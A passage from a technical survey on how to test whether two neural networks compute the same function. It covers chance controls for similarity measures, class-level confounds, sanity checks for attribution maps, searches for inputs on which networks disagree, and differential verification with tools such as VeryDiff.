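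Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that making networks wider or deeper also systematically inflates common measures of similarity between activations. They re-examined the claim that networks trained on different kinds of data converge on one representation of the world. When they used mismatched inputs to correct for this effect, most of the convergence in measures of overall structure disappeared, but the networks still agreed about which inputs were each other's nearest neighbours.

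Depth inflates scores partly because researchers often report the best-matching pair of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs to choose from. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs. If their chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would average about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. The control therefore has to select the best pair in the same way. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) applies the same random order to every layer, takes the maximum over all pairs, and repeats this to find a threshold $c$. It sets scores at or below the threshold to 0 and rescales the rest so that 1 is still the maximum. One formula with these properties is $\max\left(0, \frac{S-c}{1-c}\right)$, where $S$ is the real score.

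For input gradients, the mismatched comparison compares $f$'s gradient for one photograph with $g$'s gradient for another. A high score on mismatched inputs means the agreement is not specific to each input, but it may still be real. For example, a linear classifier has the same input gradient everywhere, so two identical linear classifiers would score 1 on both matched and mismatched inputs.

### Removing the true label

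Reordering all the inputs doesn't reveal agreement that comes from the true label. Suppose networks $f$ and $g$ score eight photographs, and a positive score means "cat".

| Photograph | $f$ | $g$ | $f$ minus class average | $g$ minus class average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Cat 3 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Cat 4 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Dog 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
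| Dog 2 | −1 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| Dog 3 | −3 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Dog 4 | −3 | −3 | −1 | −1 |

Both networks classify every photograph correctly. Each has an average score of 0 and an average squared score of 5, and the average product of their scores is 4, so the correlation is 4/5, or 0.8. But each network's average score is 2 for cats and −2 for dogs. Subtracting these class averages from the scores reduces the correlation to 0, so the original correlation came entirely from both networks separating cats from dogs.

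When the eight photographs change places only with others of the same class, the correlation still averages 0.8, so class accounts for all of the original 0.8. Over all possible reorderings, the correlation averages 0. From that control alone, the original 0.8 would seem to be agreement about individual photographs.

With two classes, suppose the class accounts for a share $s$ of the variance in each network's scores, and the correlation within classes is $r_w$. The overall correlation is then

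$$r = s + (1-s)\,r_w.$$

In the example, $s = 0.8$ and $r_w = 0$. If the class accounted for only half of the variance, the same overall correlation of 0.8 would mean a within-class correlation of 0.6, which is substantial agreement about individual photographs.

The same correction works for other signals. For gradients and attribution maps, one subtracts each network's average gradient or map for the class. For training-example influence, the class of the training example also matters, because any competent network will probably rely more on training photographs of cats than of lorries to recognise a new cat. The correlation should therefore be computed separately within each class of training example.

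The correction tests only whether the networks agree on anything beyond the correct class, although agreement on the class is also part of what they compute. It can also make very similar networks look unrelated. If both give nearly every cat a probability of 0.999, the remaining within-class differences may be mostly noise. Seed pairs need the same correction so that their within-class correlation can serve as a baseline for the cross pair's.

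### Building the mismatched comparison correctly

Properties other than the true label can also make two networks agree. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026), sentence position mattered most. The researchers asked 18 language models to rank the sentences of 120 web documents by importance, kept each model's top 20%, and compared the selections with passages that ordinary readers had highlighted for their own purposes.

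GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, from rival developers, shared 62.3% of their selected sentences. Models and readers both favour certain parts of a document, so Nakayashiki and Watanabe replaced each selected sentence at random with one of similar position and length. These new selections still overlapped by 42.0%, which leaves only 20.3 points for the models' shared judgement of the content. A comparison with purely random selections of 20%, which would share 20%, would have put that figure at 42.3 points. For two readers, the overlap was 29.2%, of which position and length accounted for 25.2 points.

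The first two attempts at this control were wrong. The first used an incorrect formula for the probability that a sentence appears in a random selection. In a check against 4,000 simulated selections, that formula misstated the expected overlap between the two models by 0.98 sentences, while the correct formula was off by 0.013.

The second error was harder to notice. The program replaced each sentence independently, so two sentences could get the same replacement, leaving the random selection with fewer sentences than the real one. Smaller selections overlap less, so the expected overlap was too low and the agreement seemed too high. The shrinkage also varied by selection method. After replacement, the selection made by truncating the document kept 78.9% of its sentences, the two models' selections kept 91.1% and 92.1%, and a random selection kept 94.3%.

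Truncation and random selection appeared to agree, which revealed the error, because two unrelated methods should score zero. With selections of 20%, their expected overlap should be 20%, but a rough calculation suggests the shrinkage would reduce it to about $0.789 \times 0.943 \times 20\% = 14.9\%$. That would create about five points of false agreement, more than the four points of real agreement between two readers.

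The corrected program never picks the same sentence twice. With this correction, all six comparisons with random selection scored within 0.006 of zero, as did the median of ten comparisons between older, rule-based methods. In the faulty version, two of those ten had scored higher than two readers did, which could have suggested that any two algorithms agree.

The range of permitted replacements also matters. When replacements had to be within 5% of the original sentence's position and length rank, 27.5% of sentences could only be replaced by themselves, so the control would have included part of the real agreement. Widening the range to 10% reduced that share to 4.3%. However, a range that is too wide no longer preserves position.

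Running the same model twice gave an upper reference for the score. Two runs of GPT-5.4 had an excess overlap of 27.2 points, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 had 20.3 points, about three-quarters as much. That pair was not typical, since the median over all 153 pairs was 9.3 points.

### Untrained networks and random labels

Some attribution maps hardly depend on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) demonstrated this with two tests that later work on attribution still uses. They compare a trained network's maps first with those of an untrained network of the same architecture, and then with those of a network trained on the same images with randomly shuffled labels. If a map reflects what the network learned, it should change in both tests.

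Several methods produced maps that barely changed. The least sensitive were Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient back to the image, and its variants. Their maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no network or training data. Chaszczewicz (2023) notes in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that only two of the methods fully passed. Many gave sensible-looking maps of a handwritten zero even when the network had been trained on random labels and performed no better than chance.

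If such a method is applied to two networks, their maps will match regardless of what the networks compute. The choice of similarity score can hide this. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo and colleagues used Spearman correlation, an index of visual similarity and a correlation between histograms of gradients. Chaszczewicz points out that some of these scores distinguished between maps that looked nearly identical.

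A failed test doesn't always mean the method is at fault. Chaszczewicz reports Yona and Greenfeld's objection that the architecture and the task can together produce plausible maps, even if the method responds to the weights in other settings. Whatever the cause, if untrained versions of $f$ and $g$ give maps as similar as the trained versions do, the similarity is not evidence that the networks learned the same function in training.

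In the random-label control, $f$ and $g$ should train on separately shuffled labels. If both train on the same shuffled labels, they may memorise the same wrong answers, and their agreement would then be real.

An untrained network can also keep more of the original than it seems to. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared how the hidden layers of language models influence their outputs. For each word $t$, they computed the direction at a hidden layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce it:

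$$v_t = J^\top u_t.$$

Here $u_t$ is the word's row in the model's output matrix, and $J$ is the average Jacobian of the final layer with respect to the hidden layer. They calculated the cosines between the directions for 1,456 words in each model, then compared the models' cosine tables using CKA. The main comparison covered 207 pairs of models from different families.

| Comparison | CKA in late layers |
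|---|---|
| Trained models | 0.78 |
| Word labels shuffled | 0.002 |
| Output matrices alone | 0.64 |
| Hidden layers randomised, trained output matrices kept | 0.57 |
| Output matrix removed by regression | 0.54 |
| Word statistics removed by regression | 0.72 |

Shuffling the words is not enough to show that the models' hidden layers learned nearly the same thing, because models with random hidden layers still scored 0.57. Transformers, like ResNets, have shortcut connections, which keep the directions $v_t$ close to the rows of the trained output matrix even when the hidden layers are random. The 0.57 is therefore not a chance level, but reflects training outside the hidden layers. The 0.54 that remains after removing the output matrix is better evidence about the hidden layers, since shuffling the words reduces it to 0.002.

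The last row of the table is a control for the training text. Any model that reads English will learn that "doctor" and "nurse" appear in similar places. Murphy and Brostow measured how often words occur together in 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text, then used regression to remove the effects of these measurements and of GloVe, a standard set of word vectors, from each model's table of cosines. The score fell only from 0.78 to 0.72, so these two summaries of the text are not the main explanation, but models could still share more complex patterns in their training data.

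Murphy and Brostow also compared language models with 19 image classifiers that had never seen text. They fitted a rotation between the two kinds of model on some class names, then used it to map a new class's direction from the language model to the classifier. Adding this direction raised the log-odds of the intended class by 3.10 on average, compared with 0.06 for a rotation fitted on shuffled names. But about two-thirds of the increase also went to closely related classes. The intended class rose more than any related class 47% of the time, compared with 29% by chance. The two kinds of model therefore share more than the shuffled control can explain, but much of what they share is about broad categories.

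Image networks trained without labels had a neighbour-agreement score of 0.140 with language models, but the same networks with random layers scored higher, at 0.174. A comparison with shuffled words alone could have made the 0.140 look like evidence of learned similarity.

### Partial correlation with a reference network

Some suspected causes are hard to describe as a list of numbers. All networks that read chest X-rays may attend to the lungs, for example. Another network can then serve as the reference. If $r_{fg}$ is the correlation between two networks' maps, and $r_{fh}$ and $r_{gh}$ are their correlations with the map of a reference network $h$, the partial correlation is

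$$r_{fg\cdot h} = \frac{r_{fg} - r_{fh}\,r_{gh}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{fh}^2)(1-r_{gh}^2)}}.$$

It equals the correlation that remains after predicting each map from $h$'s by linear regression and keeping only the errors.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduces OSCAR, a method built on this idea. It tests whether a network relies on a shortcut, such as using a person's gender to predict whether their hair is blond. OSCAR takes the following steps.

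1. Train a reference network on data where the shortcut doesn't help, and another network to predict the shortcut attribute itself.
2. Divide every test image into regions, and rank the regions by their average attribution for each network.
3. Take the median rank of each region over all test images, which gives one profile per network.
4. Compute the partial correlation between the profiles of the tested network and the attribute network, with the reference network's profile removed.

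In the face experiment, all but 50 of the 10,000 photographs used to train the tested network showed either a blond woman or a man who was not blond. The partial correlation with the gender network was 0.96 to 0.97 for one architecture and 0.85 to 0.86 for another. In chest X-rays where a lung condition coincided with the patient's sex, it was 0.76 to 0.92, and in brain scans it was 0.89.

These values mean more because Achara and colleagues also varied the strength of the shortcut. As they added exceptions to the training data, the partial correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays and became negative for the faces. A simpler test, using a linear classifier to read gender from the activations, barely distinguished the shortcut network from the reference network. It scored 0.982 on the first and 0.972 on the second, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both networks contained the information,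 but their maps showed that they relied on it very differently.

A single reference network removes too little. Suppose three networks' profiles consist of a common pattern plus independent noise from their seeds, and every pair has a correlation of 0.8. Then $f$ and $g$ share nothing that $h$ lacks, yet the formula gives

$$\frac{0.8 - 0.64}{1 - 0.64} \approx 0.44,$$

because the noise in $h$ hides part of the common pattern. Using the average profile of ten reference networks reduces this to about 0.09. The noise could have raised OSCAR's values too, but it wouldn't explain why they fall as the shortcut weakens.

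OSCAR's significance test is also too lenient. It shuffles the regions 10,000 times, which treats their values as independent, but neighbouring regions tend to have similar attributions. For a 224-pixel image, the Grad-CAM map of a ResNet50 has 49 cells before enlargement, but some profiles had 256 regions. Achara and colleagues also resampled the images for confidence intervals, but this does not correct for the similarity between neighbouring regions.

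The reference should be a network that has the suspected trivial cause of correlation but has not learned the function that $f$ and $g$ may share, such as a network trained on random labels. If the reference had learned that function too, the correction would remove the agreement the test is meant to detect.

### Equally accurate networks that use a different rule

A measure might pass all these controls and still give any two accurate networks a similar score. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) asked whether measures of activations respond to changes that affect behaviour (*sensitivity*) but not to changes that don't (*specificity*).

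One test of specificity compared the layers of BERT models trained from different seeds. Corresponding layers should be fairly similar. But under PWCCA, a weighted form of canonical correlation analysis, one model's seventh layer was further from the other model's seventh layer than from any other layer in its own model. CKA passed this test.

To test sensitivity, they deleted parts of the last layer's activations, starting with the directions in which the activations varied least. They counted a change as detected once it exceeded the typical distance between two seeds. They also trained a simple classifier on the remaining activations to label sentences as positive or negative. Its accuracy was 80% with nothing deleted, compared with 50% for guessing.

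| Measure | Share of directions deleted before detection | Accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Orthogonal Procrustes is the distance that remains between two sets of activations after rotating one to fit the other as closely as possible. CKA was the last measure to detect a difference because the few directions with the most variation dominate its formula. By then, the activations had lost more than half of their advantage over guessing.

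Ding and colleagues then measured how well each distance tracks differences in behaviour. They used the most accurate model in a collection as the reference, and calculated each other model's distance from it and the difference in their accuracy. The table gives the Spearman correlation between distance and difference in accuracy for language models.

| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
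|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Matching questions to answers | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and deleted directions | Positive or negative sentences | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

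The third row comes closest to comparing equally accurate networks that follow different rules. That test used 100 copies of BERT, fine-tuned from different seeds to decide whether one sentence implies another. The copies had similar accuracy on familiar examples. On sentence pairs that share words without the first implying the second, their accuracy ranged from 0% to nearly 60%, so some copies relied much more on word overlap than others. All three measures partly detected this difference, even though they were computed only from activations on familiar examples.

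The measures detected little or nothing in the last two rows. They did no better for 100 image classifiers tested on blurred, noisy or otherwise damaged pictures, where the average correlations were 0.06 for Procrustes and 0.04 for CKA, possibly because accuracy varied less in these collections than in the test with misleading word overlap. A small distance between activations did not guarantee that two networks would behave alike on unfamiliar inputs.

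The same check applies to gradients, attributions and influence scores. A convenient way to train a network that uses a different rule is to add a shortcut to its training data, as Achara and colleagues did, and keep the architecture and settings unchanged. This network will match $f$'s accuracy on data where the shortcut works. If $f$ scores as similar to this network as it does to $g$, the measure cannot support a claim that $f$ and $g$ use the same rule. The test inputs must include some on which the two rules give different answers, because otherwise comparing outputs could not distinguish them.

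### Minimum controls for each kind of signal

The controls that use rescaled copies, mismatched inputs and untrained networks require no extra training. The random-label and shortcut controls each require at least one extra training run, so the minimum set below includes them only where the other controls leave an obvious gap.

| Signal | Minimum controls |
|---|---|
| Predicted labels and errors | Chance correction for accuracy, separate scores for each class, and an estimate of each input's difficulty from other networks |
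| Probabilities and logits | A rescaled copy, and inputs mismatched within each class |
| Input gradients | A rescaled copy, inputs mismatched within each class, and untrained networks |
| Feature attributions | The controls for input gradients, networks trained on random labels, and an edge detector if the inputs are images |
| Training-example influence | Reordered and rescaled copies, test inputs mismatched within each class, and separate correlations for each class of training example |
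| Any signal used to claim a shared rule | The controls for that signal, and an equally accurate network with a different rule |

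## Searching for inputs where the networks differ, and proving there are none

Two networks that rarely disagree on test data may still disagree often on inputs unlike it. Suppose every training photograph of a cow also shows grass. One network could learn to recognise cows and the other to recognise grass, and they would give the same answers on similar photographs. They would disagree only on an unusual picture, such as a cow on a beach.

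### Equal on the test set, different elsewhere

The best-known demonstration is *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019), which introduced the 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT that Ding and colleagues later used. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of a small final classifier and the order of the training examples. On new sentence pairs from the same source as the training data, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average.

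McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a test set that exposes shortcuts such as relying on word overlap. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. The best and worst copies must therefore have disagreed on at least 66% of these pairs, while two typical copies disagreed on about 7% of familiar pairs.

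Most of HANS did not reveal this difference. Results were reasonably consistent across copies on five of its six main categories, and no copy scored above 4% on one kind of passive sentence. An unusual test set can therefore miss a large difference between networks if it doesn't target the feature they differ on. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up in which the copies that relied on the shortcut and those that did better lay in separate low-error regions of weight space. That suggests the copies found two types of solution, whereas Konda's elliptic-curve networks formed no clusters.

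In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found the same problem in image recognition, medical imaging and other fields. They call a recipe *underspecified* if it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. In one experiment, they trained 50 ResNet-50 classifiers that differed only in seed, and fine-tuned a larger network, BiT, 30 times. They tested both groups on ImageNet and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

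| Test images | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 disagreement | BiT accuracy | BiT disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 16.0% | 86.2% | 6.4% |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 50.9% | 52.0% | 25.3% |

Disagreement between ResNet-50s tripled on ObjectNet, but much of the increase occurred because the images are harder. Fort and colleagues' formula, which uses only the networks' accuracies, predicts disagreement of about 42% on ImageNet and 93% on ObjectNet. Actual disagreement was 38% of the predicted level for ImageNet and 55% of the predicted level for ObjectNet, so the networks became less alike, but by much less than a factor of three.

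The spread in accuracy is stronger evidence. When D'Amour and colleagues heavily pixelated the ImageNet photographs, the standard deviation of accuracy between ResNet-50 networks trained from different seeds rose from 0.1 to 2.4 percentage points. Harder images alone would lower every network's accuracy without making some networks much more accurate than others. Accuracy on the original photographs also barely predicted which networks would do well on the pixelated ones.

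More recently, Fehlauer and colleagues found that the predictions of larger language models trained from different seeds slowly became more alike late in training, while those of smaller models never did. The models also agreed more on common words and function words, such as "the", than on rare words and content words. An average over ordinary text gives common words the most weight, so it can hide disagreement about rare ones.

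*From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) reports more reassuring results. It compared language models trained from three seeds on how often they preferred a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. Most results hardly depended on the seed. The few that varied more tended to involve constructions the models had only partly learned, with accuracies of around 75% where guessing gives 50%. Partly learned skills are therefore a sensible place to start looking for differences. There is little evidence of this kind for the largest current models.

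### Choosing the test inputs

| Inputs | What close agreement supports | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | The networks are interchangeable on data from this source | Rare inputs, and features that always occur together in this source |
| Shifted data, such as damaged images or a new camera | They also agree under the changes tested | Every other kind of change |
| Random or synthetic inputs | They respond alike far from the training data | Differences on realistic inputs |
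| Inputs optimised to cause disagreement | A search of this strength found no difference | Differences the search cannot reach |

Shifted data is most useful when the rules that the networks could plausibly have learned give different outputs on it. For the cow classifiers, that means photographs of cows away from grass and of grass with no cows in it. Blurring the photographs might lower both networks' accuracy without showing whether they learned different rules.

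*Black Boxes, White Noise* (Farmahinifarahani and Lopes, 2023) uses random inputs to look for copied or similar classifiers without access to the original training or test data. Its most accurate method has the following steps.

1. Generate 20,000 inputs made of random numbers between −1 and 1.
2. Run both classifiers on all of them.
3. For each class, compute the Spearman correlation between the probabilities that the two classifiers give it.
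4. Average over the classes. A result of at least 0.2 counts as similar, and a result of 0.1 or less as dissimilar.

In about 1,000 comparisons, mostly with classifiers from GitHub, this method was right 94% of the time. But "similar" was defined loosely. For example, a network counted as truly similar to a digit classifier if it classified more than 65% of a standard set of digits correctly. The test therefore detects whether two networks do the same task, a much weaker condition than computing the same function.

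The method also failed when the architectures were very different. Farmahinifarahani and Lopes used it to compare a convolutional digit classifier with 41 other networks that could recognise the digits, nearly all without convolutional layers, and it identified none of them as similar. In a controlled experiment, a plain network with 98.2% accuracy and a convolutional one with 99.2% had a correlation below 0.1 on random inputs, although they could disagree on at most 2.7% of the test digits.

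The low correlation on noise is a failure if the goal is to find copies, but it is correct if the goal is to test whether two networks agree on every possible input, because their outputs on noise really are different. That difference matters little if the networks will only ever be shown digits. High agreement on noise can also be misleading, since it may come mostly from a shared architecture. Comparing untrained networks of the same architectures would check for that.

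Counting matching labels on random inputs can also mislead, because two classifiers that each favour certain labels could agree often by chance. One digit classifier labelled far more of the noise images "5" than anything else. Farmahinifarahani and Lopes therefore altered random inputs until the reference network predicted every class about equally often. On these inputs, counting matching labels identified 12 of the 41 digit classifiers that the correlation had missed.

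### Optimising an input to force a disagreement

A tester can construct an input on which two networks disagree, rather than wait for one to turn up. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) proposes gradually changing a noise image until two models classify it differently. The aim was to find out which models classify images as people do. If one model classifies an image as a 3 and the other as a 7, any person's answer is evidence against at least one of them. The method doesn't need the correct label, unlike a search for ordinary adversarial examples.

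One way to write the objective uses the same margin as datamodels, but for any class $c$ and not only the correct one:

$$m^f_c(x) = z^f_c(x) - \max_{j \neq c} z^f_j(x).$$

The margin is positive exactly when $f$ predicts $c$. To make $f$ answer $a$ and $g$ answer $b$, the search tries to solve

$$\max_{x \in R}\ \min\left\{m^f_a(x),\ m^g_b(x)\right\},$$

where $R$ is the set of inputs the search may use. Any positive value is a disagreement. Suppose that at some image $f$'s margin for "cat" is 2 and $g$'s margin for "dog" is −1.5. The objective is −1.5, so the next step changes the pixels in the direction that raises $g$'s margin. If $f$'s margin later becomes the smaller one, the search switches to $f$. After each step it moves the image back into $R$ if necessary. A thorough search repeats this from many starting points and for many pairs of classes.

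How to interpret a disagreement depends on $R$. If $R$ contains all possible images, the search may find a disagreement on an image that looks like noise. Restricting $R$ to images within a small distance of real photographs ensures that any disagreement is on a recognisable picture. Text can't change by small steps, so a search over text has to replace words or tokens and keep the replacements that raise the objective.

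MAD competition, an older method, is more suitable when the outputs are scores instead of labels. It changes an image to raise or lower one model's score while holding the other's fixed, then repeats this with the models' roles swapped. A large change in one score with no change in the other is direct evidence that the functions differ.

### Deciding whether the disagreement matters

A good search will nearly always find an input on which two networks disagree. Tiny, carefully chosen changes to a photograph can alter most classifiers' answers, and they rarely alter two networks' answers at exactly the same point. A search will therefore find disagreements even between networks that differ only in seed, so finding one between networks trained with different recipes provides almost no information about the recipes.

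The search's success rate on cross pairs should be compared with its success rate on seed pairs from both recipes. Every pair should get the same starting inputs, the same $R$, and the same number of steps and restarts, and the experimenter should tune the search as carefully for seed pairs as for cross pairs. Suppose that, within a fixed small distance, the search succeeds from 40% of photographs for seed pairs and 42% for cross pairs. The recipes then look about as easy to separate as two seeds. If the cross-pair figure were 80%, changing the recipe would have made a real difference. As with disagreement rates, the uncertainty depends on the number of networks as well as the number of photographs.

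A second check uses networks that were not used in the search. Suppose there are ten networks per recipe, and a search on one from each finds a photograph that the network from recipe $A$ classifies as a cat and the one from $B$ classifies as a dog. If the other nine networks from $A$ all classify it as a cat and the other nine from $B$ all classify it as a dog, the recipes differ on it. If both groups are divided in about the same way, the disagreement is specific to the two networks used in the search. To search for differences between recipes directly, one can take the minimum in the objective over several networks from each recipe and keep the rest for this check.

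An unsuccessful search is hard to interpret because the search may just be weak. A positive control tests this by fine-tuning a copy of $f$ to answer differently on a narrow group of inputs, then checking whether the search finds that group when comparing the copy with $f$. If it doesn't, its failure to find differences between $f$ and $g$ is poor evidence that they agree. If it does, that failure rules out differences about as easy to find as the planted one, though harder ones may remain.

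### Bounding the difference over a whole region

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a statement about every input in a region, such as all the images obtained by changing each pixel of a photograph by a small amount. It passes the whole region through both networks, layer by layer, and calculates limits guaranteed to contain every possible value. If the limits on $f - g$ lie strictly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, the networks are epsilon-equivalent on that region. Wider limits don't show whether the networks are epsilon-equivalent, because the actual range of $f - g$ may be narrower.

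The following pair has one input, $x$, between −1 and 1:

$$f(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad g(x) = 1.9\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1.1x).$$

Bounding each network separately gives a range of 0 to 2 for $f$ and 0 to 2.09 for $g$, so $f - g$ could be anywhere from −2.09 to 2. This range is too wide to be useful because it allows $f$ to be at its highest while $g$ is at its lowest, which never happens for the same $x$.

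*Differential verification* avoids this by tracking the difference itself.

1. The numbers entering the two ReLUs are $x$ and $1.1x$. They differ by $-0.1x$, which is between −0.1 and 0.1.
2. A ReLU can shrink a difference but can't enlarge it or reverse its sign. If $h_f$ and $h_g$ are the ReLU outputs, $h_f - h_g$ is therefore also between −0.1 and 0.1.
3. The final difference is $2h_f - 1.9h_g = 2(h_f - h_g) + 0.1h_g$. Since $h_g$ is between 0 and 1.1, the difference is between −0.2 and 0.31.
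4. To tighten this, split the region at zero. For negative $x$, both ReLUs give zero and the difference is exactly zero. For positive $x$, the difference is $2x - 2.09x = -0.09x$.

The difference is therefore always between −0.09 and 0, which proves epsilon equivalence for any $\varepsilon$ above 0.09.

The fourth step works because it keeps a formula in $x$ instead of just an upper and a lower limit. VeryDiff, a tool introduced in *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024), stores such formulas for both networks and for their difference. When a ReLU's input could have either sign, no linear formula is exact, so the tool adds an error term. For instance, when $x$ is between −1 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ lies between $0.5x$ and $0.5x + 0.5$. If the accumulated errors make the limits too wide, VeryDiff splits the region in half and tries again.

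For a layer with weight matrices $W_f$ and $W_g$, the third step becomes

$$W_f h_f - W_g h_g = W_f(h_f - h_g) + (W_f - W_g)h_g,$$

plus the difference between the biases. Both terms are small when the networks have similar weights and activations, as a network and its lightly edited copy do. Separately trained networks usually have neither.

The method can fail even when the two functions are identical. Let $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and let $g$ be the same network with its two neurons in the opposite order. The difference is always zero, but comparing neurons by position only bounds it between −4 and 4. Bounding each network separately gives a tighter range of −3 to 3. Reordering the neurons would solve this example, but networks trained from different seeds generally have no exact matching. Splitting at zero also solves it, but in larger networks each ReLU whose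 input can have either sign may double the number of cases, so 100 such neurons could produce up to $2^{100}$ cases.

To prove top-label equivalence, VeryDiff calculates, for each pair of classes $a$ and $b$, how far $g$'s score for $b$ could exceed its score for $a$ on inputs where $f$ ranks $a$ first. With ten classes, this means up to 90 linear optimisation problems per region. If no result is positive, the labels always match.

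Tracking the difference does not help with this condition. In Teuber and colleagues' tests, it slightly reduced the number of successful proofs. To exclude inputs where $f$'s top two scores are almost tied, they suggest requiring the same label only where $f$ gives its answer a probability of at least $\delta$. At such inputs, $f$'s top logit exceeds every other by at least

$$\ln\frac{\delta}{1-\delta},$$

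which is about 2.2 for $\delta = 0.9$. By the $2\varepsilon$ rule for epsilon equivalence, two networks whose logits never differ by more than 1.09 must then agree wherever $f$ is at least 90% confident.

### Why no verifier can be fast on every pair

Once someone has found an input on which two networks differ, it is easy to check by running both networks. Problems whose solutions are easy to check belong to a class called NP, and the hardest of them are NP-complete. No known algorithm solves all cases of an NP-complete problem efficiently. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues proved in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) that finding a violation of epsilon equivalence between ReLU networks is NP-complete. Proving that no violation exists is therefore coNP-complete.

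The proof starts from a known hard problem, deciding whether a network $N$ has any input that satisfies a list of linear constraints on its input and output. The first network is $N$ itself. The second consists of $N$ and an encoding of the constraints, built so that the two networks violate epsilon equivalence exactly when some input satisfies all the constraints. A fast equivalence checker would therefore also solve the original problem quickly.

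The 2024 paper on VeryDiff proves that top-label equivalence is coNP-complete too. Its construction needs only two classes.

1. The first network outputs $s + 1$ and $s - 1$, where $s$ is one of $N$'s outputs. It always chooses the first class.
2. The second network calculates $d$, the largest amount by which any constraint's left side exceeds its limit. This is negative only if the input satisfies every constraint strictly.
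3. The second network outputs $d$ and $-d$, so it chooses the second class exactly when $d$ is negative.

The labels differ on an input if and only if that input satisfies all the constraints. Deciding whether such an input exists is hard because ReLU networks can compute logical operations. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, $1 - q$ is "not $q$", and $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$ is "$q_1$ or $q_2$ or $q_3$". A network can therefore encode 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies every statement in a list of three-part "or" statements.

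These theorems are about the worst case, so a verifier may still handle a particular pair quickly, especially when the second network is a slightly changed copy of the first.

### What current tools can prove

In all of VeryDiff's tests, the second network was a pruned copy of the first, with some neurons or weights removed. The time limit for each proof was two minutes on one processor core, or ten minutes for the particle networks.

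| Task and size | Changes to the copy | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance: 5 inputs, a few hundred hidden neurons | 5–30% of neurons removed | Outputs within 0.05 | 150 of 306 proved, 153 disproved |
| Handwritten digits: 784 inputs, 200 hidden neurons | 5% of neurons removed | Outputs within 1 | 352 of 701 proved |
| Handwritten digits: 784 inputs, up to 3,072 hidden neurons | 21% or 51% of weights removed, then retrained | Outputs within 1 | 484 of 3,200 proved, 310 disproved |
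| Particle detection: 16 inputs, 40–160 hidden neurons | 10–50% of neurons removed, then retrained | Same label where the original is confident | 77 of 1,600 proved, 1,427 disproved |

The digit regions were small, allowing either slight changes to every pixel of a reference image or any change to between 15 and 24 pixels. The many disproofs for the particle networks are unsurprising, since some pruned copies had lost more than half of their accuracy. In one case, VeryDiff proved in 300 seconds that a network with 40 hidden neurons matched a copy with 10% of its neurons removed wherever the original was at least 90% confident.

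The success rate for digits fell from about half to 15% in the tests with retrained copies, although some of those networks were also much larger. A separate experiment, with networks that classify rice, better isolates the effect of the weights. Tracking the difference typically made proofs more than 100 times faster when the total difference in weights was below 20, but the advantage shrank as the weights differed more.

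In *CEG4N*, Matos, Bessa and colleagues (2022) use verification to guide quantisation, which saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits. One program proposes a number of bits for each layer, and a verifier searches near reference examples for an input that the compressed network labels differently from the original. If it finds one, the next compressed network must give that input the same label as the original does. The largest networks they tested had 300 ReLUs each.

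Other methods don't depend on the networks having similar weights. The 2021 paper by Teuber and colleagues describes an earlier tool, MILPEquiv, which turns both networks into one optimisation problem and can compare different architectures. The paper's example of a pair that MILPEquiv handled well has 84 ReLUs in total and takes images of only 64 pixels as input.

Proofs exist for much larger models, but they are for an easier problem. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) checks whether implementations of one model in different software frameworks are equivalent. Tools of this kind can use algebraic rules to rewrite one computation into another. Networks trained from different seeds have different weights, and no such rule rewrites one into the other.

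None of these results shows that a verifier can prove that two independently trained networks of useful size are equivalent. Most such pairs aren't equivalent anyway. If two classifiers disagree on 6% of test images, no correct verifier can prove that they always agree on a region containing those images.

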